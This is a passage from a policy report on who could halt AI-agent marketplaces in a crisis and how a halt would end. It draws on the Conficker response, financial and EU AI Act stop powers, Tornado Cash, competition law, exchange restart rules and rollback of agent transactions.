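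A similar attempt against Srizbi, another network of infected computers, had failed in late 2008 because the security firm FireEye could not afford to keep registering the addresses after about two weeks. By January 2009, the security company Support Intelligence was paying to register 500 Conficker addresses a day, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). The company asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and where Piscitello worked.

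On 3 February, ICANN, Microsoft, law enforcement and the companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz met in Atlanta. Only three companies ran the five domains between them, which made agreement easier, and ICANN waived the registration fees. By 12 February, the group had registered every Conficker address for the next ten days, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

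The author released a new version later that month. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 addresses a day, spread over about 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de). National bodies ran most of these domains. The group had less than three weeks to organise more than 100 countries, and ICANN had never tried to reach all the national operators in an emergency. Piscitello reports that some of ICANN's contact details were wrong or led to people without the authority to act. Some operators would not block anything without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority cooperated.

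The Rendon Group reports that members considered their greatest success to be keeping the author from taking control of the infected machines. This was largely their own verdict, since the study relied on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft. Despite the blocking, the new version had reached nearly a million computers, and it could pass instructions directly from one infected machine to another without any web address. Piscitello calls the containment temporary. About seven million computers were still infected in October 2009, which members considered their greatest failure.

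The blocking took down a few legitimate websites, whose owners complained and soon got them back. The group had no regulator's authority to take down websites, and The Rendon Group notes that some might question the blockers' right to do so.

The response to Conficker is only mildly encouraging for agent markets. The Atlanta meeting took place 74 days after the worm appeared, whereas agents could cause a stampede overnight. Registries also had little reason to leave meaningless addresses open, while a marketplace that stays open when its rivals halt may win their customers. ICANN had contracts with the companies that ran .com and the other general endings, and could change the terms, but no body has that power over agent marketplaces.

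Success also made the group harder to run. By late March, its mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make major decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams. The Rendon Group's recommendations, written with core members, include hiring two or three staff to keep track of the volunteers and agreeing early on who may use shared data. They also call for both a leadership team with a formal decision process and consensus without hierarchy, which are hard to combine. For a halt to work in seconds, operators would need to agree on the decision rule beforehand.

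### Response teams and shared security signals

Computer emergency response teams, or CERTs, are a permanent form of this cooperation. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. They collect reports of attacks, publish warnings and put the right people in touch. Staff from the Carnegie Mellon team contacted Neustar, which ran .biz, for help with Conficker. In 2010, ICANN proposed a similar team for the domain name system. It also created a fast way for operators of general domain endings to request a temporary exemption from their contracts during an emergency.

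Response teams can generally advise but not give orders. Four weeks before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A team for agent marketplaces could keep a tested list of contacts, run drills and pass on alerts within minutes. This would help operators who wanted to halt know when to do so, but the team could not force the others to halt.

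Software can pass on some warnings faster than people can. Under OpenID Shared Signals, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, one company agrees to send another signed messages about security events, such as a password change or an account takeover. Google already runs a service of this kind, which warns other companies' apps when it suspects that someone has hijacked a user's Google account.

If marketplaces subscribed to such messages, the issuer of the café agent's credential could tell them all that it was void, without waiting for it to expire. Sites that had not subscribed would keep accepting it. A market-wide halt would need a new type of message with the kind of trade to stop and the start and end times.

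Shared Signals also lets the receiver decide what to do with a message. An acknowledgement shows only that the message arrived, so a marketplace could acknowledge a halt signal and keep trading. Public tests have mostly shown that different vendors' products can exchange the messages, and they provide little evidence of how many attacks the messages have stopped.

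## Which governments and regulators could order a halt

A response team can only advise a marketplace to stop, while governments and regulators can order some companies to stop. Almost all of their powers apply to a single firm, product or kind of asset, and lawmakers wrote none of them for a market of AI agents.

### Where financial law ends

A financial regulator's power depends on who is trading and what they trade. If a London broker lets an AI agent buy shares for clients and the agent misbehaves, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can restrict the broker's business, immediately if the matter is urgent, and can require venues to suspend trading in a share. If the same software books a lorry and rents server space for a manufacturer, the FCA has no comparable power over the haulier or the cloud host, because neither company needs its permission to do business and neither service is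 a financial instrument.

American law makes a similar distinction. The CFTC's emergency powers apply to futures, including the freight-rate futures that exchanges list, so the agency could halt trading in those while agents kept booking ships. In the underlying market, it can pursue fraud and manipulation but cannot suspend ordinary deals.

Finance has detailed rules on kill switches, which apply to trading firms. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every venue immediately. In the United States, a 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send to exchanges. Knight Capital, a large broker, broke that rule in August 2012, when faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460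 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million. In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring firms that trade futures by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once, but it dropped the plan in 2020 in favour of broad risk principles for exchanges.

These rules require each firm to be able to stop its own software, so a regulator that wanted to stop ten firms would find ten working shutdown controls. The company that runs the café's bean-buying agent has no such duty.

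Among international bodies, IOSCO, the association of the world's securities regulators, has come closest to addressing trading spread across several venues. In its 2018 recommendations on volatility controls, it urged venues that trade the same or related instruments to communicate when one of them triggers a control. The recommendations are not binding, and they were written for venues that a securities regulator already supervises.

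Financial law comes nearest to ordinary agent trade in its control of payments. Under section 191 of Britain's Banking Act 2009, the Bank of England can direct the operator of a recognised payment system, such as Visa Europe or Mastercard, to take or stop a particular action. On a plain reading, the Bank could order both to decline payments made with agents' tokens, whatever the agents were buying. This is an inference from the statute, and such an order would need a more serious threat than a few bad purchases. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, Denton (2025) argues more generally that financial infrastructure offers "pragmatic, scalable, and reversible chokepoints" for controlling agents. Reversibility is an advantage because a bank can reissue a cancelled token the next morning.

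Britain also has a newer regime for "critical third parties", which are suppliers that many financial firms depend on. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, financial regulators can make rules for it and give it directions. A cloud host or model provider could qualify, but the regime would cover only its services to the financial sector. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) stressed the importance of putting the regime into operation.

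### What Breeden and Hall said

The Bank has also asked whether markets with AI traders need their own circuit breaker. Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, raised the question in a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. She said the simulations that the Bank is running with the BIS and the Bundesbank could test three possibilities. Markets that use agents might already be resilient enough. Developers might be able to write public policy goals into what the agents pursue. Or the markets might need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a "market meltdown".

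She presented the guardrails as a question for research. She proposed no rule, threshold or date, and did not say who would operate the switch. Computer Weekly made the idea sound further along. Its article *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* opens by reporting that the Bank is exploring such switches, whereas in the speech she asked whether they are needed.

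Her question also concerned trading in financial markets, and she did not mention a halt when she turned to shopping and payments. Britain's Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents, according to a note to the speech. So even if the simulations led to a circuit breaker, it would probably not cover households' energy tariffs.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, spoke again about AI traders on 11 November 2026, in a talk titled "Principals and Agents" at a workshop on quantitative finance. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall warned autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, the standing offers that let others trade.

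A halt works better against some of these dangers than others. A price threshold can detect volatility, but colluding agents may hold prices steady at too high a level, which would not trigger a volatility breaker. If agents stop offering to trade, a halt may only formalize a stop that has already happened, as in the hidden halts in Europe, unless it gives other buyers time to arrive.

For now, the Bank of England's normal response to trouble is much slower than a circuit breaker. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank would tend to raise a concern with the firms involved before speaking to regulators, Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In January 2026 the committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected that description in April, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance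 Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* adds that the Financial Policy Committee has asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Survey data give some support to the Bank's caution. Business Quarter reports that a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 found that 46% of firms in its full sample had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even so, the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

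The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. They include management oversight, testing and incident handling, which each firm carries out itself. In June, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks further.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole conference, recommends segmented markets that keep a human fallback. Brunnermeier worries that AI agents may learn how people think while people cannot anticipate the agents. If agents had their own segment, a regulator could close it and let people keep trading. South Korea's "sidecar" already does something like this for program trading in shares, but it works only where a venue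 can tell software from people.

### What the EU's AI Act can switch off

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, treats AI mostly as a product. Several of its articles provide for stopping one.

| Article | Who acts | What stops | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That system, by a stop button or similar procedure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
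| 20 | The system's provider | A high-risk system that breaks the rules | Same dates |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Its own use of a high-risk system that presents a risk | Same dates |
| 79 | National authorities | One AI system, first in one country and then across the EU | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | The European Commission | One general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the best-known stop control. A provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The duty was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment agreed that year postponed it to two later dates. The earlier date applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

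An agent that buys coffee beans or compares tariffs is not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 does not require its maker to give it a stop button. Even if it did, each household would have its own button, so a halt across 100,000 households would require all of them to press their buttons at about the same time.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, if an authority finds that an AI system presenting a risk breaks the Act, it must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system and must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take matching steps.

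This is how the Act extends one country's measure to the whole EU, but the process takes weeks or months and covers only one AI system at a time. The risk must also be to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the tariff example, an inspector who examined the agents one at a time would find no fault in any of them.

Article 93 reaches further, because one general-purpose model can run many companies' agents. The Commission can ask a model's provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, which could stop a large part of the agent population, along with everything else that runs on the same model. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, so the article is better suited to a dangerous model than to a sudden rush of trading.

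Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, can reach several marketplaces at once. It imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon's store. Article 36 lets the Commission require one or more of these platforms to take steps for up to three months, but only during a serious threat to public security or public health, and only if a board of national regulators recommends it. Each platform chooses its own measures, so Amazon could limit how fast agents buy while a rival only posted warnings, and both might satisfy the Commission.

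### Rules in other countries

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of models under their control. Copies outside the developer's control could have kept running. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. A later law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not include the shutdown requirement.

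Britain has no general AI statute, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The widest British power to order a halt comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to supplies of money, food or energy. The regulations last at most 30 days, and lapse after seven unless Parliament approves them.

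This Act could cover a whole market, whoever runs the agents. Ministers could use it if agents emptied the country's food wholesalers, but they could hardly use it for a cycle in tariffs. The government did not use it even in the 2020 pandemic, relying on public health law instead.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds a user breaking the law through its service to warn the user, limit functions or suspend the service. These measures apply to one account at a time. The Cybersecurity Law gives officials a much broader power to temporarily restrict network communications in a chosen region, with the State Council's approval, to deal with a major threat to public security. That would stop agents trading there, along with nearly all other online activity.

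In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. This voluntary guidance advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what the agents can reach, keep people accountable and monitor the agents once they are running.

### How the EU court judged an emergency power

Nobody has challenged a halt on agent marketplaces in court, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a similar power. In March 2012 the EU gave ESMA, its markets authority, power to restrict short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. ESMA could ban traders directly from short selling and override national regulators. Britain, then a member, asked the court to strike the power down.

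Britain argued in case C-270/12 that the law left too much to ESMA's discretion, relying on *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment that limits how far EU institutions can hand policy choices to other bodies. It also argued that the EU could not base a power to issue such decisions on Article 114 of its treaty, which exists to harmonise national laws. The court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, agreed with the second point.

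The court rejected the whole challenge on 22 January 2014. It found that the law limited ESMA's powers tightly enough for judges to review how it used them. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to the markets or to financial stability, and only if national regulators had failed to deal with it. It had to consult other bodies first, and each measure would expire after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

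ESMA has used the power sparingly. In March 2020 it lowered the threshold at which traders had to report short positions from 0.2% to 0.1% of a company's shares. A separate regulation gives it a comparable power over financial products, which it used to stop the sale of binary options (yes-or-no bets on a price) to retail customers across the EU from July 2018. It renewed the ban every three months until national bans replaced it.

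The ruling suggests that the EU could use ordinary legislation to give an agency power to halt agent marketplaces, as long as the law set the conditions and the time limit. Those conditions would be harder to write than the ones for ESMA's power because, unlike short selling, agent trade so far has no definition and no list of the assets it covers.

### Orders that cross a border

Each of these laws applies only to activity connected to the jurisdiction that made it. The short-selling rules apply to EU-listed shares even if the seller is in New York. The AI Act covers foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. But even when a law covers a foreign company, the authority may not be able to stop it directly. If a marketplace has no staff, bank account or servers in Europe, a European authority has to work through someone it can reach, such as the card network that pays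 the marketplace.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

The United States tested how far a government order can reach a program in August 2022, when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash and made it illegal for Americans to use. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mixes many people's deposits, which makes it hard to trace who withdrew what. The Treasury alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019.

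Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its main contracts in 2020, so nobody could change them or switch them off. Six users sued over the Treasury's sanctions on it, and a federal appeals court ruled for them on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 emergency law that lets the President block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The court held that the immutable contracts were not property because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. It also rejected the argument that they were a service someone provided.

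The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The court ruling binds only the federal courts in three southern states, and it does not settle whether the Treasury can sanction contracts that somebody can still change, which include many with a pause function. It also did not protect the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the founders, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges.

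While they lasted, the sanctions also showed that an order can delay transactions when many intermediaries obey it and others do not. Most Ethereum validators let specialised companies assemble their blocks, and several of these companies left out transactions with sanctioned addresses. At the peak in November 2022, about 79% of new blocks came through services that did this, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) put the share at 46% over a longer period and found that the affected transactions took 85% longer to enter the ledger.

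Arithmetic gives the same delay. If 46% of blocks leave out a transaction and the rest accept it, the transaction waits 1/0.54, or 1.85, blocks on average, which is 85% longer than one block. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the average wait is about 22 seconds. At 79% it is 57 seconds, and even at 99% it would be only about 20 minutes.

The same formula applies to any halt in which a deal goes through if one operator accepts it, even when most refuse. It did not apply to the Sui theft, because a large enough group of Sui validators can block a transaction outright. Ethereum validators that complied with sanctions left sanctioned transactions out of their own blocks but still accepted other validators' blocks that contained them. To enforce a full halt on Ethereum, a government would also have to make validators reject those blocks, and many validators live in other countries.

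### What governments agreed in 2026

The steps governments took on AI in 2026 may not fill this gap. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should stay under human control.

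A channel like this could carry a warning that a stampede had started on one country's platforms. Neither government has announced any duty to halt trading when the other asks, and because they distrust each other, each has reason to doubt such a request. A country that complied would also lose business.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Auditors could check whether a company's kill switch works, but the announced steps do not give anyone the power to order several companies to use theirs.

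Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". Burnham's proposal of 30 November covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Human oversight could include the ability to stop an agent, but the proposal does not mention a joint halt of markets. Disclosure might help more, because regulators in one country could learn of a problem while it was still small.

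The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to covering such a halt. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each country decides for itself, and the clause is meant for lasting bans, so it would be poorly suited to a 15-minute trading pause.

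### What operators risk if they halt without an order

In most crises among agents, operators would have to decide for themselves whether to halt trading, and their own customers could sue them. A marketplace's terms normally allow it to suspend accounts, but how much that protects it depends on what it stops. Refusing new orders for an hour probably breaks few contracts, but freezing payments for goods already shipped may break thousands.

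Under English law, some standard terms that allow a business not to perform a contract at all must pass a test of reasonableness. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation requires a platform that suspends a seller to give its reasons by the time the suspension begins, though the Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025. A marketplace that kept its halt triggers secret, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would have to explain a suspension without revealing the threshold.

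An official order can protect those who obey it from liability. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every American state, a seller who fails to deliver because of a good-faith effort to obey a government order does not break the contract, even if the order later proves invalid. In Britain, a Bank of England direction under the Banking Act can also protect a payment system's operator from claims for damages, if the direction is meant to reduce a threat to financial stability.

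Stock exchanges have similar protection when they act as regulators. In December 2003 Nasdaq halted trading in Corinthian Colleges shares after a sudden fall, then cancelled some of the trades. An investment firm sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that Nasdaq was immune. British law also shields recognised exchanges from damages for regulatory acts, unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights. When the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading in March 2022 and cancelled about $12 billion of trades, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street used the human rights exception to claim more than $470 million, but they lost twice. Amazon and Meta have no such immunity because they are not regulators.

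Competition law is the bigger obstacle to a joint halt. Suppose energy retailers A, B and C agree to refuse each other's customers for a week, to stop agents switching between them. They may want to calm the market, but each could also raise its prices without losing customers to the other two. The agreement would look like a cartel sharing out customers. In the EU, fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The deposits described earlier, which a platform would lose by staying open, would increase the legal risk, because rivals would be punishing a company for serving customers.

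American courts have heard both likely defences, self-regulation and public safety. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas bond dealer without giving the dealer a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this broke the antitrust laws, because the exchange's duty to regulate itself did not justify a boycott without fair procedures. In 1978, a professional society argued that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and A, B and C would have to argue something close to that.

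A marketplace faces less antitrust risk if it closes for its own reasons than if it agrees with others to close, because American courts don't treat similar conduct alone as an agreement. If every smaller site independently chose to close whenever the largest one did, there might be no conspiracy to prosecute, but meeting to arrange the closures would probably be one. Operators can also share warnings more safely than decisions. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

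An agreement might also qualify for an exemption under EU law if its benefits outweigh the harm, consumers get a fair share of them, and the restriction goes no further than necessary. A ten-minute pause with a public trigger and an outside auditor has a better chance of qualifying than a week-long pause that the retailers control. But the companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and may learn years later that they were wrong.

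Governments can remove that uncertainty quickly. In March 2020 Britain suspended part of its competition law so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic. In the United States, section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision. Members who follow an approved agreement have a defence to antitrust claims, and to claims for breach of contract if the breach was mainly due to emergency action under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 for medical supplies.

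Operators could in principle write a halt plan under the same section before any crisis. The President would first have to find a direct threat to national defence, which under this Act includes protecting critical infrastructure. Agents that disrupted fuel purchases for power stations might meet that test, but agents searching for cheap flights would not.

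## How a halt ends, and how the power is limited

Legal protection encourages operators to halt trading, but someone also has to restart it. American stock exchanges have the most experience with restarts. They rewrote their procedure after 24 August 2015, when the pauses worked as designed but many restarts went wrong.

### The restarts of 24 August 2015

Asian share prices had fallen overnight, and New York opened to a rush of selling. The NYSE runs part of its opening by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, were already trading, and many plunged. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 pauses, of which 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Late openings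 cannot fully explain the turmoil, because a fund of Nasdaq shares also swung violently even though every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

Part of the trouble was how trading resumed. Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $95 falls to $70 and pauses. The exchange reopens it with an auction, but the auction price can be at most 3% from the last trade, a limit that the NYSE's sister exchange Arca was using in 2016. The fund therefore reopens at $72.10, although buyers would pay far more. Buyers whose orders were not filled immediately push the price up 5%, which triggers another pause. The fund goes through three such pauses before it gets back to $95. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that SEC staff found Arca's reopening auctions that day left many orders unmatched.

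Other exchanges made the restarts less predictable. They could resume trading ten minutes into a pause if the primary listing exchange had not reopened the share. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* reports that some sent waiting orders back to brokers and others kept them. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, concluded that the rules for stopping trading had worked but the rules for restarting it had not. It had an interest in blaming the exchanges' rules rather than the design of its members' funds, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed with its conclusion.

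The late openings also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. The S&P 500 took its prices from each stock's primary exchange, so a stock that had not yet opened on the NYSE counted at Friday's closing price. The index was down 5.2%, but at the prices people were paying, the same stocks had fallen 8%, past the 7% threshold, according to an SEC staff note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. A monitor of agent marketplaces could make the same mistake if it kept using the last figures from a site that had stopped reporting.

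### How a share reopens now

The exchanges scheduled a common procedure for 20 November 2017. An SEC order in the Federal Register (2017) sets out the version for exchanges that reopen by computer. Take a share with a reference price of $25 that has paused at its lower band, $23.75:

1. For five minutes the primary exchange collects orders and works out the price at which the most shares would change hands.
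2. That price must lie between $22.56, which is 5% below the band the share hit, and the old upper band of $26.25. There must also be no unmatched market orders, which accept any price. If both conditions hold, the exchange matches the orders at that single price.
3. If the price would be $21.80, the exchange waits another five minutes and lowers the floor by the same amount again, to $21.37. The ceiling stays where it was.
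4. If buyers and sellers still do not balance, the exchange goes on extending the pause and widening the range on the side where the pressure is.

The exchange stops processing cancellations in the last five seconds before an auction, so nobody can place a large order to move the expected price and then withdraw it. Under these rules, the $70 fund would stay closed for about half an hour while its ceiling rose in steps of $3.50. That is longer than its four separate pauses combined, but nobody would sell at $72 in between.

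Every other exchange must now wait for the primary exchange's price and new price bands before it resumes trading. The only exception in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) is a technical fault at the primary exchange. Other exchanges may then resume trading after ten minutes, with bands three times as wide for the first 30 seconds. Any market that gives one body the power to restart trading needs a similar exception, because a fault at that body would otherwise keep every venue shut.

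There is stronger evidence that reopening auctions find a good price than that they calm the market. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, found from Nasdaq data that pauses improved price discovery but did not calm the market. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reports on a study of the March 2020 halts by the exchanges' global trade association. The study found that conditions generally improved after trading resumed, but that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one share.

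### The cancelled trades of 2010

An exchange can also undo trades. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress as chairman of the SEC that officials from each market agreed on a rule on the evening of the Flash Crash. They cancelled any trade between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. This removed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

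If a share had traded at $40, an investor who sold it at $15 got it back, but one who sold at $17 did not. The rule could also hurt firms that had helped by buying during the crash. Suppose a trading firm bought a share at $15 and sold it at $18. The exchanges would cancel the purchase and let the sale stand, so the firm would have to deliver a share it no longer owned. If the price had returned to $40, the firm would have to buy a replacement at that price and would lose $22 instead of earning $3.

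Several firms asked the SEC to let exchanges correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc*, 2010). The SEC instead approved fixed price thresholds that everyone could know in advance, such as 30% when a disruption affected 20 or more stocks.

Price bands later made most cancellations unnecessary. Since 2022, a trade inside the bands generally stands, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BYX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022). If a fault blocks a halt message, an exchange officer must cancel trades made after the halt began. Marketplaces could adopt the same rule for deals made while slow sites are still closing, but only if nothing has shipped.

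### One order for servers, stopped at each stage

Cancelling a share trade changes entries in a few ledgers, but cancelling a purchase of goods may require a delivery lorry to turn back. Suppose a halt begins while a company's agent is buying 20 servers from a distributor's agent at £8,000 each, or £160,000 in all.

| Stage reached | What already exists | Sensible treatment | What goes wrong otherwise |
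|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | A quote, valid until 5 p.m. | Let it lapse and ask for a new one | The buyer's agent accepts a dead price when it restarts |
| Acceptance | A contract, and perhaps parts on order | Keep the contract and move its deadlines by the length of the halt | The distributor is left with parts for servers nobody is buying |
| Payment | Money sent, servers still in the warehouse | Ship the servers, or hold the money with a neutral party | The buyer has neither money nor servers |
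| Delivery | A lorry on the road | Finish | Servers sit in a depot and nobody knows who is responsible |

The case for letting a deal finish grows with each stage, because more people have acted on it, and with the length of the halt. If a faulty order costs £30,000 to reverse after delivery and delaying a sound one costs £5,000 a day, a three-hour halt costs about £625 per sound order, so pausing everything is worthwhile if more than about 2% of orders are faulty. A three-day halt costs £15,000 per sound order, so it is worthwhile only if more than a third are faulty. A short halt can therefore freeze every order, while a long one should let paid orders through unless there is a specific reason to distrust them, such as hacked agents sending servers to false addresses.

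### Escrow and underwriting

The payment stage is the most dangerous, and the usual remedy is escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money until the goods arrive. But escrow often runs on a timer. If the money goes to the seller 48 hours after delivery unless the buyer's agent objects, and a halt prevents the agent from objecting for 72 hours, the buyer pays for 20 broken servers. A halt has to stop these timers along with the trading, and extend any deadline for cancelling a purchase. EU consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but a company buying servers has no such right unless the contract provides one.

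*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a fuller framework, the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller firms proposed in April 2026. For a simple task, the agent provider's fee sits in escrow until somebody verifies the work. When an agent handles the customer's own money, the provider must also post collateral, and an underwriter can, for a premium, promise to reimburse the customer if the agent fails. In the server order, the provider's fee would go into escrow, and the underwriter would cover the £160,000.

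*RAILS* (2026), a related proposal, lists four ways such a job can end: the fee is released, the payment is refunded, the collateral is forfeited or a claim is paid. Suspension is not one of them, so the money in a halted job would presumably stay locked until somebody judged the outcome. The standard also leaves others to price losses, as its paper, *Quantifying Trust* (2026), explains, and that is a serious gap in a market-wide crisis. An underwriter that covers 10,000 jobs at £500 each pays out £50,000 if 1% fail, but £2 million if a stampede ruins 40% of them at once. It would need large reserves or a clause that excludes market-wide failures, and the clause would leave customers without cover when they most needed it.

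### Agents that wake up with old instructions

One way to undo what an agent did before it stopped, such as the café's mistaken order for 500 kilos of beans, is to pair each step with an action that reverses it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this to the saga, a database technique that splits a long transaction into smaller ones that can each be reversed. For the servers, software would recall the shipment, refund the money and then release the stock. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the duty of carrying out these steps to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the organisation deploying it, the platform or both. If it is both, they need to agree beforehand who goes first, or the buyer may get two refunds.

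A restarted agent can also do new damage. Operators often save an agent's state at intervals and restore the last copy after an interruption. If that copy dates from before the payment, the agent's records will show the order as unpaid, and it will send another £160,000. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds that restoring an earlier state can invalidate facts that an agent's security depends on.

*Serving a Revisable World* (2026) deals with a smaller version of the problem, in which a user changes an agent's task halfway through. Its rule is to withdraw the old plan's permission to affect anything before the new plan takes over. After a halt, an operator could likewise cancel every permission the agent held, compare the agent's records with the seller's and the bank's, and only then let it act again.

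### Who decides that the cause is gone

An exchange can reopen trading in a share once it finds a price at which orders balance, and nobody has to certify that the cause of the halt is gone. That is enough when the problem was the price, but a balanced price doesn't show that a hacked tool or a faulty update has been fixed.

The operator whose system failed knows most about the repair, but it loses money every minute it stays closed. An outside inspector has less reason to hurry but needs longer to understand the fault. In aviation, the regulator decides when flights can resume. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again only in November 2020, after examining Boeing's changes. Few marketplaces could survive a closure that long, so an inspector would have to know their systems before a crisis.

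Letting agents back in small groups would be faster, and it suits software faults, which a few agents can reveal. But a small group could fail to reveal a stampede. If 1% of the 300,000 households in the earlier tariff example returned first, their 3,000 switches would not strain any retailer, and the cycle might start again when the rest came back.

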